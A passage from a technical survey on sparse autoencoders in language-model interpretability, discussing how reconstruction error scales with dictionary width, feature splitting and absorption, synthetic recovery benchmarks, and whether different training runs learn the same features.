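The other common measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation. Researchers often compare this with the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros, and score the SAE by the share of that damage it avoids. The SAE with 16 million learned features that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%. However, zeros do so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicts equally well. With the SAE's output in place, GPT-4 predicted as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

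### How the error changes with width

In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised squared error of TopK SAEs of different widths $n$ and numbers of active features $k$. The SAEs read a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In a slightly rearranged form, the fit is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

with

$$A = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

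The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and shrinks faster when more features are active. The second doesn't depend on width at all. Including a constant like this made the fits substantially better, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. The formula gives these values:

| Width | Error at $k=32$ | Share from the constant | Error at $k=128$ | Share from the constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
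| 16,384 | 0.51 | 39% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 56% | 0.28 | 64% |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.23 | 76% |

Halving even the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary width takes a dictionary 23 times as wide at $k=128$ and 71 times as wide at $k=32$.

Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might exist because activations contain something like unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error would take a dictionary about 33 million times as wide. A decline that slow looks like a constant over any range of widths that researchers can test.

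*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive newer fits, using 844 public SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection that cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The fitted exponent varied a lot between layers. It was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value five-sixths of the way through the layers, but lower in the middle and final layers.

Their fitted exponents also depend heavily on whether the fit includes a constant. For three layers of Gemma 2 2B, fits without a constant gave exponents from 0.12 to 0.23, while fits with one gave 0.38 to 0.40. Only six of the 68 layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a constant. The widest SAEs were also the furthest from fully trained, so some of the apparent levelling off may be due to short training.

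### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector itself. They collected about 247,000 activations each from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ran them through public SAEs, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx.$$

The linear error is $Bx$, the part of the reconstruction error that a matrix $B$ can predict from the activation $x$, and the rest is the nonlinear error. If a missing feature has a direction that nothing else in the activation uses, a matrix can pick it out, so the feature ends up in the linear error. A matrix mostly can't predict mistakes that depend on which learned features cross their thresholds, so most of that error is nonlinear.

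The matrix explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error. That share fell as SAEs got wider, since the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error barely changed. In their main example, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, the nonlinear error stayed near 12.2% of the activation's variance for widths from 16,384 to about a million. The total followed

$$\text{FVU}(W) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

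where $W$ is the width. Because only the linear error shrinks as an SAE learns more features, Engels and colleagues reason that the features it has yet to learn must be there. They attribute the shrinking part to these absent features. The gap between 0.186 and 0.122 is then linear error that would remain at any width. Their fit gives this breakdown:

| Part of the error | Width 16,384 | Width 131,072 | Width 1,048,576 |
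| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent features | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Linear error that remains | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.251 | 0.219 |

The pattern also held for individual tokens. Wide and narrow SAEs did worst on mostly the same tokens, and the nonlinear error on a given token hardly changed with width. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAEs widened, but those layers had fewer SAEs to compare.

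### Do the two parts contain different things?

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. One test uses the fact that a linear function can predict the squared length of a sum of perpendicular features if each has a fixed strength when active. For example, suppose two features point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and have strengths 3 and 2 when active. The dot product of the activation with $(3,2)$ then equals the activation's squared length, which is 9 when only the first feature is active, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. For real SAEs, the squared length of the linear error was much easier to predict from the activation than that of the nonlinear error.

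They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 16,384-wide SAE. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The new SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that part has some structure and may contain unlearned features too.

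Adding either part of the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

To explain the results, Engels and colleagues propose that the error is a sum of three things:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}.$$

The dense part of the error is whatever in the activation isn't a sparse sum of directions. The introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes with features it has learned. On this account, the linear error comes mostly from the dense part and from features the SAE hasn't learned, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

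They tested the split on artificial activations whose parts they controlled. The method worked well when they built the activations from an SAE's own outputs. Its estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. It failed when they used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without any noise, the supposedly nonlinear error changed as they removed features, when it should have stayed constant.

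Superposition is a probable reason for the failure, since a matrix acting on 4,000 dimensions can't separate tens of thousands of overlapping missing features from the learned ones. Real feature directions are not random, and the successful test used more realistic directions. Still, some of the error labelled nonlinear could come from missing features.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) provides independent evidence that activations have a dense part. It studied learned features that fire on a large share of tokens, such as ones that track position in the text. When the researchers removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. The dense signals were therefore in the model and not a by-product of SAE training. But SAEs do learn these signals, so they don't reveal what the unlearned dense part contains.

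### Three explanations for error that persists

Why does so much error remain in very wide SAEs? The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen as width grows | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A long tail of rare features | The error keeps falling as the SAE learns rarer features | Keep the width but narrow the range of texts |
| Features with several dimensions or curved shapes | The error falls slowly, and many new entries go to features the SAE already covers | Look for groups of entries that divide up one concept |
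| An encoder too simple to find the best code | Some error stays, because new entries don't improve the encoder | Keep the dictionary and search for a better set of active features |

### A long tail of rare features

If SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, the features still missing from a wide dictionary are individually rare but may be very numerous. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, each doubling of width would remove about the same amount of error until the features ran out. The Gemma curve flattens instead, falling by 0.060 between widths of 16,384 and 131,072 but by only 0.031 over the next eightfold increase. A steeper frequency distribution would also flatten the curve, but the error would then approach zero, not 0.186. Rare features alone therefore don't explain the curve well, unless the short training of the widest SAEs has distorted it.

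A different experiment supports this explanation more directly. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. Medical text presumably involves fewer features than text in general, so a dictionary of the same width can cover a larger share of them. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width, and a smaller part of their error was linear. One would expect both results if general SAEs leave out many specialised features for lack of room. But the medical SAEs were also trained on the kind of text they were tested on, including its repetitive question format, so not all of the improvement is due to having more room.

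### Features with several dimensions

GPT-2 small represents the day of the week as a circle, and a feature with this kind of shape needs several learned features even when it is common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for ages, temperatures, colours and years in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

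Two pairs of opposite directions are enough to represent a flat circle, but the five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained all tended to spread each shape over many more learned features than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, firing once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself. These SAEs explained more than 85% of the variance, and together their features reproduced the shapes fairly well. So a curved feature can use up dictionary entries instead of adding to the error.

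The model of Michaud and colleagues, in which frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ entries. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, common features absorb most of the new entries, and the number learned grows only as

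$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

while the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. For points on spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. One of their rough guesses for $\alpha$, borrowed from how language models improve with size, is 0.34. With those values, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would learn only about 220 times as many features, and its loss would fall by less than 30%.

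If SAEs did this on a large scale, many decoder directions would have a near-duplicate. Michaud and colleagues found few near-duplicates in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours were dead. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the problem, at least in that layer, but it doesn't rule out the looser spreading that Bhalla and colleagues found, where several features share a shape without pointing in the same direction.

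Features with many dimensions can also require more active directions than an SAE allows. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations that each combined four features of up to 16 dimensions. Reconstructing four 16-dimensional features exactly generally takes 64 directions. At an L0 of 32, an SAE can avoid error only by learning directions for particular points, which requires an enormous dictionary. The paper's alternative design activates directions in groups, and needed an average of 1.2 groups of 16 directions to capture a 16-dimensional feature.

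### Curved surfaces and the constant term

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature explains much of the constant term. Sums of a few directions form flat regions, so they can only approximate even a small patch of a curved surface. To test this, they trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces, varying curvature and number of dimensions separately. The number of dimensions largely determined how fast the error fell with width, and alone accounted for 82% of the variation among surfaces with at least seven dimensions. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width, accounting for 51% of the variation compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reproduced flat surfaces almost perfectly.

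The Gemma results are consistent with this. In both models, the layers with higher estimated curvature and dimension had higher constants, but the comparison covers only three layers per model.

Curvature can make extra width very inefficient at reducing error, but it doesn't set a strict lower limit on that error. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have an entry for every possible activation, which would leave no error. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that, with few active features, curvature leaves an error that even an infinite dictionary can't remove. Its conclusion is more careful and describes an error that extra width "reduces only slowly" over the widths researchers can train.

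### An encoder that can't find the best code

An SAE's encoder estimates the strength of every learned feature in a single step, so it can get strengths wrong that a search would recover exactly, as in the triangle of three features. The loss of accuracy compared with the best possible code is called the amortisation gap.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder that applies one matrix and then a simple threshold function can't find the right code for every activation. The theorem applies when activations have fewer dimensions than features and at least two features are active at once, under conditions that let a search recover the features. For GPT-2 small, the encoder's 16,384 scores are all linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so they can't vary independently. The theorem doesn't limit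 how far an encoder falls short on real text, where it only has to do well on inputs that occur.

To test how much the error depends on the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that adds one feature at a time based on what is still unexplained. With the same number of active features, the total error fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error fell from 0.122 to 0.117.

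This suggests that the encoder is a minor cause of the error, though the test probably understates its role. Gradient pursuit is an approximation and can miss the best combination. The dictionaries had also adapted to the simple encoder during training, and training with a better encoder from the start might have produced better directions.

### How much of the error is due to width

For the 16,384-wide SAE in the Gemma example, the part of the error that shrinks with width is 0.125 out of 0.311, or 40%. For the SAE with about a million features, it is 15%. These shares depend heavily on where the fitted curve levels off. With gradient pursuit, Engels and colleagues obtained

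$$\text{FVU}(W) \approx 0.136 + 2.342\,W^{-0.272}.$$

On this curve, width accounts for 55% of the error at a width of 16,384 and 28% at a width of one million. Both curves use the same dictionaries, so the drop in the estimated constant from 0.186 to 0.136 comes from a modest improvement in choosing the active features. The two curves also differ at large widths by more than the reported 3 to 5%, another sign that the fits are rough.

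Missing features could account for an even larger share of the error. Error from a tail of extremely rare features would look constant over this range of widths, and longer training might help the widest SAEs most. But some of the improvement from widening an SAE comes from splitting features it already had. In Bussmann and Leask's stitching test, new features accounted for only about half of the improvement from doubling the width. If the same were true at a width of 16,384, missing features would account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the error.

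So for this layer and L0, it is fair to attribute roughly half of the error of a 16,384-wide SAE to insufficient width, and a much smaller share of the error of a million-wide one. Allowing more active features reduces some of the error that added width does not remove. In Gao and colleagues' fit, the constant falls from 0.20 to 0.18 as $k$ rises from 32 to 128, and Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error falls as L0 rises.

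## Does a wide enough dictionary recover the true features?

A true feature can be missing even from a dictionary wide enough to include it. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better and contain features for rarer concepts, but they may also replace a narrower SAE's general feature with several specific ones, or keep the general feature but stop it from firing on some of the inputs it should cover.

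### One feature becomes several

Feature splitting occurs when a wider SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues described it in their SAEs for a 512-neuron layer. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 learned features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

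One of the three features fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. The language model can use the distinction between letters and digits because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. Accordingly, the digit feature raised the probability of digits much less than the letter feature did.

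Splitting doesn't always follow a tree, because features in one SAE can both split and merge to form the features of the next. It can also produce many features for a single word. One of the SAEs had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. In a narrow SAE, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "denominator". In a wider SAE, a feature for "the" in machine learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

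Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features. Related features would lie close together, and a narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with one coarser feature. If this is right, a narrow dictionary is a summary of a wide one, and choosing the exact width matters less. But a wide dictionary would recover the true features only if splitting stopped once the SAE reached them and didn't break up the general ones, and neither is guaranteed.

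### Why a general feature stops firing

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found learned features that seem to track a general property but don't fire on some inputs that have it. They called this problem "feature absorption". In their main example, an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". The word "short" always has both properties.

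Suppose the two true features have perpendicular directions $w_S$ and $w_{\text{short}}$ of length 1, and both are active with strength 1. An SAE that has learned them exactly needs two active features for the word "short". It could instead turn the "short" entry toward the sum of the two directions and switch the S entry off for this word:

$$w_S + w_{\text{short}} = \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{w_S + w_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt2}.$$

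The encoder can do this by giving the S entry a negative weight on the "short" direction, so that its score on "short" drops to zero. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second reduces a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, and an L1 penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the change frees a place for another feature. The S entry still works on other words, so their reconstruction doesn't get worse.

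The researchers confirmed this in a toy test with four perpendicular true features and four learned ones. When the true features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second true feature could be active only together with the first, the first learned feature fired only when the second true feature was inactive, and the second learned feature's direction became the sum of the two true features' directions. The dictionary had room for every true feature, so a lack of width didn't cause this failure.

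### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by showing Gemma 2 2B a few examples and then asking it to name the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the learned feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

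None of the public SAEs tested matched the probes. In a 16,384-wide SAE for layer 3, the S feature had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for "short" and its variants fired there instead. That feature's cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the S direction.

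The model depended on that small S component. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

They then counted such cases in four steps:

1. Find the learned feature for a letter, along with any others it has split into.
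2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Measure how much each active feature contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature contributes far more than any other and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The evidence for absorption comes mainly from the large contribution, because the similarity threshold in the last step excludes little. About one in nine random directions would pass it in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the measure misses cases where the contribution is split among several features or where the general feature fires weakly.

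The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 learned features than in those with about 16,000, and higher at lower L0. Extra width gives an SAE more specific features, and each can absorb part of a general one. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. General features returned in the widest SAEs of Peng and colleagues, but the number of active features had also risen with the width.

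Absorption may also affect how well wide SAEs preserve a model's behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 learned features on Qwen3-1.7B. For the outputs of attention blocks, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers at the same L0. The paper suggests splitting and absorption as possible causes but doesn't test either. Both widths used the same training settings, so the wider SAEs may simply have been harder to train.

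Absorption and hedging both mix general and specific features, but extra width affects them in opposite ways.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main cause | Squared reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Is the specific feature in the dictionary? | No | Yes |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | The specific feature almost never occurs without the general one |
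| What happens to the general feature | Its direction gains part of the specific one | It stops firing when the specific one fires |
| Effect of more width | Usually less hedging | More absorption at the same L0 |

### A benchmark with too many features on purpose

When an SAE trained on a real model misses a feature, researchers can't tell whether the SAE was too narrow. With synthetic data, they know how many true features there are and can set the SAE's width to match.

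SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 true features, but its recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries. The SAE is deliberately too narrow because SAEs for language models presumably are too. On average, 34 of the true features are active at once. About two-thirds of all the features belong to trees, and two features with the same parent are never active together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45 and scored each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it most resembled. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. A width of 4,096 doesn't rule out a perfect score either, since Chanin's ideal SAE has that width and matches its 4,096 features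 exactly. Training doesn't find that solution, at least partly because mixing missing features into the learned ones lowers the squared error.

The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. With fewer dimensions, where the true features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. A more powerful encoder can use accidental overlaps to reduce the error, so it doesn't necessarily help an SAE find the true features.

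### Two hundred runs without a full recovery

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and enough entries for every true feature. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions and strengths from 1 to 2 when active. A setting called the nesting fraction controlled how many features could be active only together with a parent. An average of four to eight features were active at once, depending on this fraction.

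The main experiment covered ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width, with 20 runs each. Nine used 256 learned features and one used 512. A run counted as a full recovery if every true feature had its own learned feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A learned feature counted as a merger if its direction was very close to a weighted sum of two true features without being close to either alone.

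None of the 200 runs recovered all the features, and none contained a merger. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) occurred. Yet the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, with an error of roughly a thousandth of the data's squared length or less. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

This is possible partly because the SAEs with 256 entries used between about 75 and 120 of them at once. An activation with 64 dimensions can usually be written exactly with 64 directions, so these SAEs could reconstruct activations without using the true directions. Plascencia counted even extremely weakly active entries, which may inflate these numbers but doesn't affect the poor match between the learned and true directions.

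Doubling the number of training updates raised the median similarity between a true feature and its closest learned one only from 0.727 to 0.729. Extra width helped a little. With nesting and penalty held fixed, doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% and the median similarity from 0.57 to 0.71. It also produced the only cases of splitting, in 5 of 20 runs.

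Plascencia then ran the full grid of 165 combinations with a faster and more common training method, for another 3,300 runs. A third of these had a width of 128, which was too small to recover every feature. The rest were wide enough, but again there were no full recoveries or mergers, and the average share of matched features never exceeded 4.6%.

### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

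Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs with at least as many entries as true features, no biases, and the same directions in the encoder and decoder. They proved that when the true features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, the true directions form an optimal dictionary.

Even with those directions, the SAE can get the strengths wrong, as in the triangle of three features. This also happens when three features have strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions and the first perpendicular to both. The second and third mostly cancel, so the SAE reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0, making the weakest feature look like the strongest. Interference vanishes when only one feature is active at a time, so Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs fully recover the true features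 only if those features are extremely sparse.

The theorem for extreme sparsity supports this conclusion only when no two true directions have a positive cosine similarity. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can meet that condition, which is 1,536 in GPT-2 small and far fewer than superposition allows.

The analysis also leaves out the sparsity penalty. Without one, a dictionary with two opposite entries along each axis reproduces every activation exactly, whatever the true features are. For the triangle, four such entries leave no error, while the true directions leave some error whenever two features are active. So the theorem's optimal dictionary isn't optimal for the triangle once the SAE has a spare entry. The examples of wrong strengths still hold, but part of the problem is that different feature strengths can produce the same activation. For example, two opposite features with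 strengths 1 and 0.8 produce the same activation as the first one alone at 0.2.

One synthetic test had 200 true features in 20 dimensions and a dictionary of 200 learned features. As the true features became sparser, each learned feature responded to fewer of them. This supports the claim that sparsity helps recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery requires extreme sparsity.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to activation coordinates that mix many true features. The mixing isn't known in advance, so the method uses each coordinate's variance as a rough guide, assuming that less mixed coordinates vary more. In the synthetic data, this weighting improved the estimated strengths when the true features weren't very sparse, and reconstruction quality stayed about the same.

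They also tested TopK SAEs on all 12 layers of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They had one language model describe each learned feature and another predict from the description when the feature would fire. Reweighting raised the accuracy of these predictions by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The features were therefore easier to describe, but this doesn't show that they were closer to the true ones.

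### Why the synthetic results differ

Simple SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the true features in the 2022 test by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but almost none in Plascencia's. One difference between the tests is how crowded the activations were, measured by the typical interference $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions.

| Test | True features | Dimensions | Active on average | Typical interference | SAE width | Result |
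| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | 512 to 4,096 | Nearly all recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | 4,096 | Best average F1 of 0.88 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 128 to 512 | At most 4.6% matched |

Crowding can't be the whole explanation. Plascencia's data was least crowded when every feature was nested, but the learned directions matched the true ones no better in that case. The penalties may have been too weak, since even the largest would shrink an isolated feature of strength 1 by only 1%. But the match was worse at that penalty than at the next smaller one, so a stronger penalty might not have helped. The type of SAE also matters, since plain TopK succeeded in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

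The result also depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Plascencia's threshold of 0.95 is strict, and full recovery requires all 256 features to pass it. In the two settings with the best match, the median similarity was above 0.7, so more than half of the true features would count as found under the 0.7 threshold that researchers often use to compare real SAEs. The closest of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the true features, though they were far from recovering the exact list.

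### Is there one correct list?

All these tests assume a fixed list of true features. Researchers disagree about whether a real model has such a list, and part of the dispute is about what happens at very large widths.

Splitting may never stop, which is one argument against a single list. Dorrell studies what an SAE with an L1 penalty would learn if it had unlimited entries and a perfect encoder. Suppose it describes part of an activation with two perpendicular features at strengths 3 and 4, so the penalty is proportional to 7. A new entry pointing along their sum reproduces the same vector at strength 5, which lowers the penalty. The length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so using a single entry never gives a larger penalty than using a combination. With enough entries, one optimal dictionary therefore gives every activation in the training data its own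 feature.

Activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder bias can share one dictionary entry, and those very close to the bias need none. But if two features vary independently in strength, their sums point in infinitely many directions. For an SAE with this penalty, Dorrell's result contradicts the conjecture that unlimited width would recover an idealised set of meaningful features.

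This argument doesn't show that no true set of features exists. It would apply equally to synthetic data built from a known list of features, so endless splitting reflects the penalty rather than the model. Real dictionaries also have far fewer latents than training activations, which can number in the billions. Finally, the argument depends on the L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* presents a more practical challenge. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared between two SAEs if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE.

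Two of the SAEs shared only 42% of their features. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these still had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, but extra width reduced it. If wider SAEs were converging on one correct list of features, we would expect the overlap to increase with width.

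Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature from one SAE had a counterpart in another about 75% of the time. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for the difference in frequency.

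Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from different SAEs lie in similar regions of activation space. They attribute this to the SAEs finding the same region but dividing it up differently. This would be expected for a feature with several dimensions. If its values spread evenly in every direction of a plane, no pair of axes is better than another, so training with different seeds can produce different axes. But the region here is large, with an effective size of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the overlap is weak evidence about any particular feature.

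Supporters of a single list can also point to the features that Peng and colleagues found to persist across widths, and to similar features that appear in different language models. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs for two models trained from different seeds. A typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

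The best counterargument is that SAEs trained with the same objective can make the same mistakes. If absorbing the S feature into "short" lowers the loss, it will do so for many seeds and widths, and the resulting features will recur even though they aren't true features.

I think the evidence suggests that different SAEs learn some of the same features. Common features with one clear direction tend to recur across SAEs, and they account for most of what SAEs reconstruct. There is little evidence so far that SAEs learn the same rare or multidimensional features, and wider dictionaries contain more of both.

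### What one SAE can tell a researcher

Most researchers work with a public SAE and can't train dozens more. If that SAE has a feature for a concept, the language model probably represents something related to it. But the label may be wrong or too broad, and the feature itself may be a mixture or an invented combination. A plausible label alone is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights also produced features with plausible automatically generated explanations.

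Not finding a feature is much weaker evidence, since even the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents a concept, and suppose the SAE never has a feature for a concept the model doesn't represent. If the SAE has features for 60% of the represented concepts of this kind, finding no feature for the concept lowers the chance to 29%. If it has features for only 5%, as might happen with rare concepts in a narrow SAE, finding none lowers the chance only to 49%.

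Finding a feature for the concept can be much more informative than not finding one, even in the narrow SAE. Suppose the SAE has a 5% chance of containing such a feature if the model represents the concept, and a 0.5% chance of containing a feature mislabelled as the concept if it doesn't. Finding a feature with that label then raises the researcher's estimate that the model represents the concept from 50% to 91%. These figures are illustrative, but the asymmetry is likely to hold whenever the dictionary is much too small and false labels are rare.

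The same caution applies when a feature is in the dictionary but doesn't fire on a particular input. In both the first-letter task and SynthSAEBench, features in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. At a high L0, they missed fewer cases but fired wrongly more often. Researchers should therefore be less confident that a concept is absent when its feature doesn't fire in a low-L0 SAE, and less confident that it is present when its feature fires in a high-L0 SAE.

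*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single SAE to predict which of its features would reappear if it were retrained with a different seed. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature fires. This worked for SAEs with 64 active features. With 256, almost no features were stable at any amount of training the paper tested.

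To find out whether a model represents a particular concept, a researcher with labelled examples should train a linear probe instead of relying on the dictionary. In the first-letter task, the probe correctly classified "short" as starting with S even though the SAE's S feature didn't fire.
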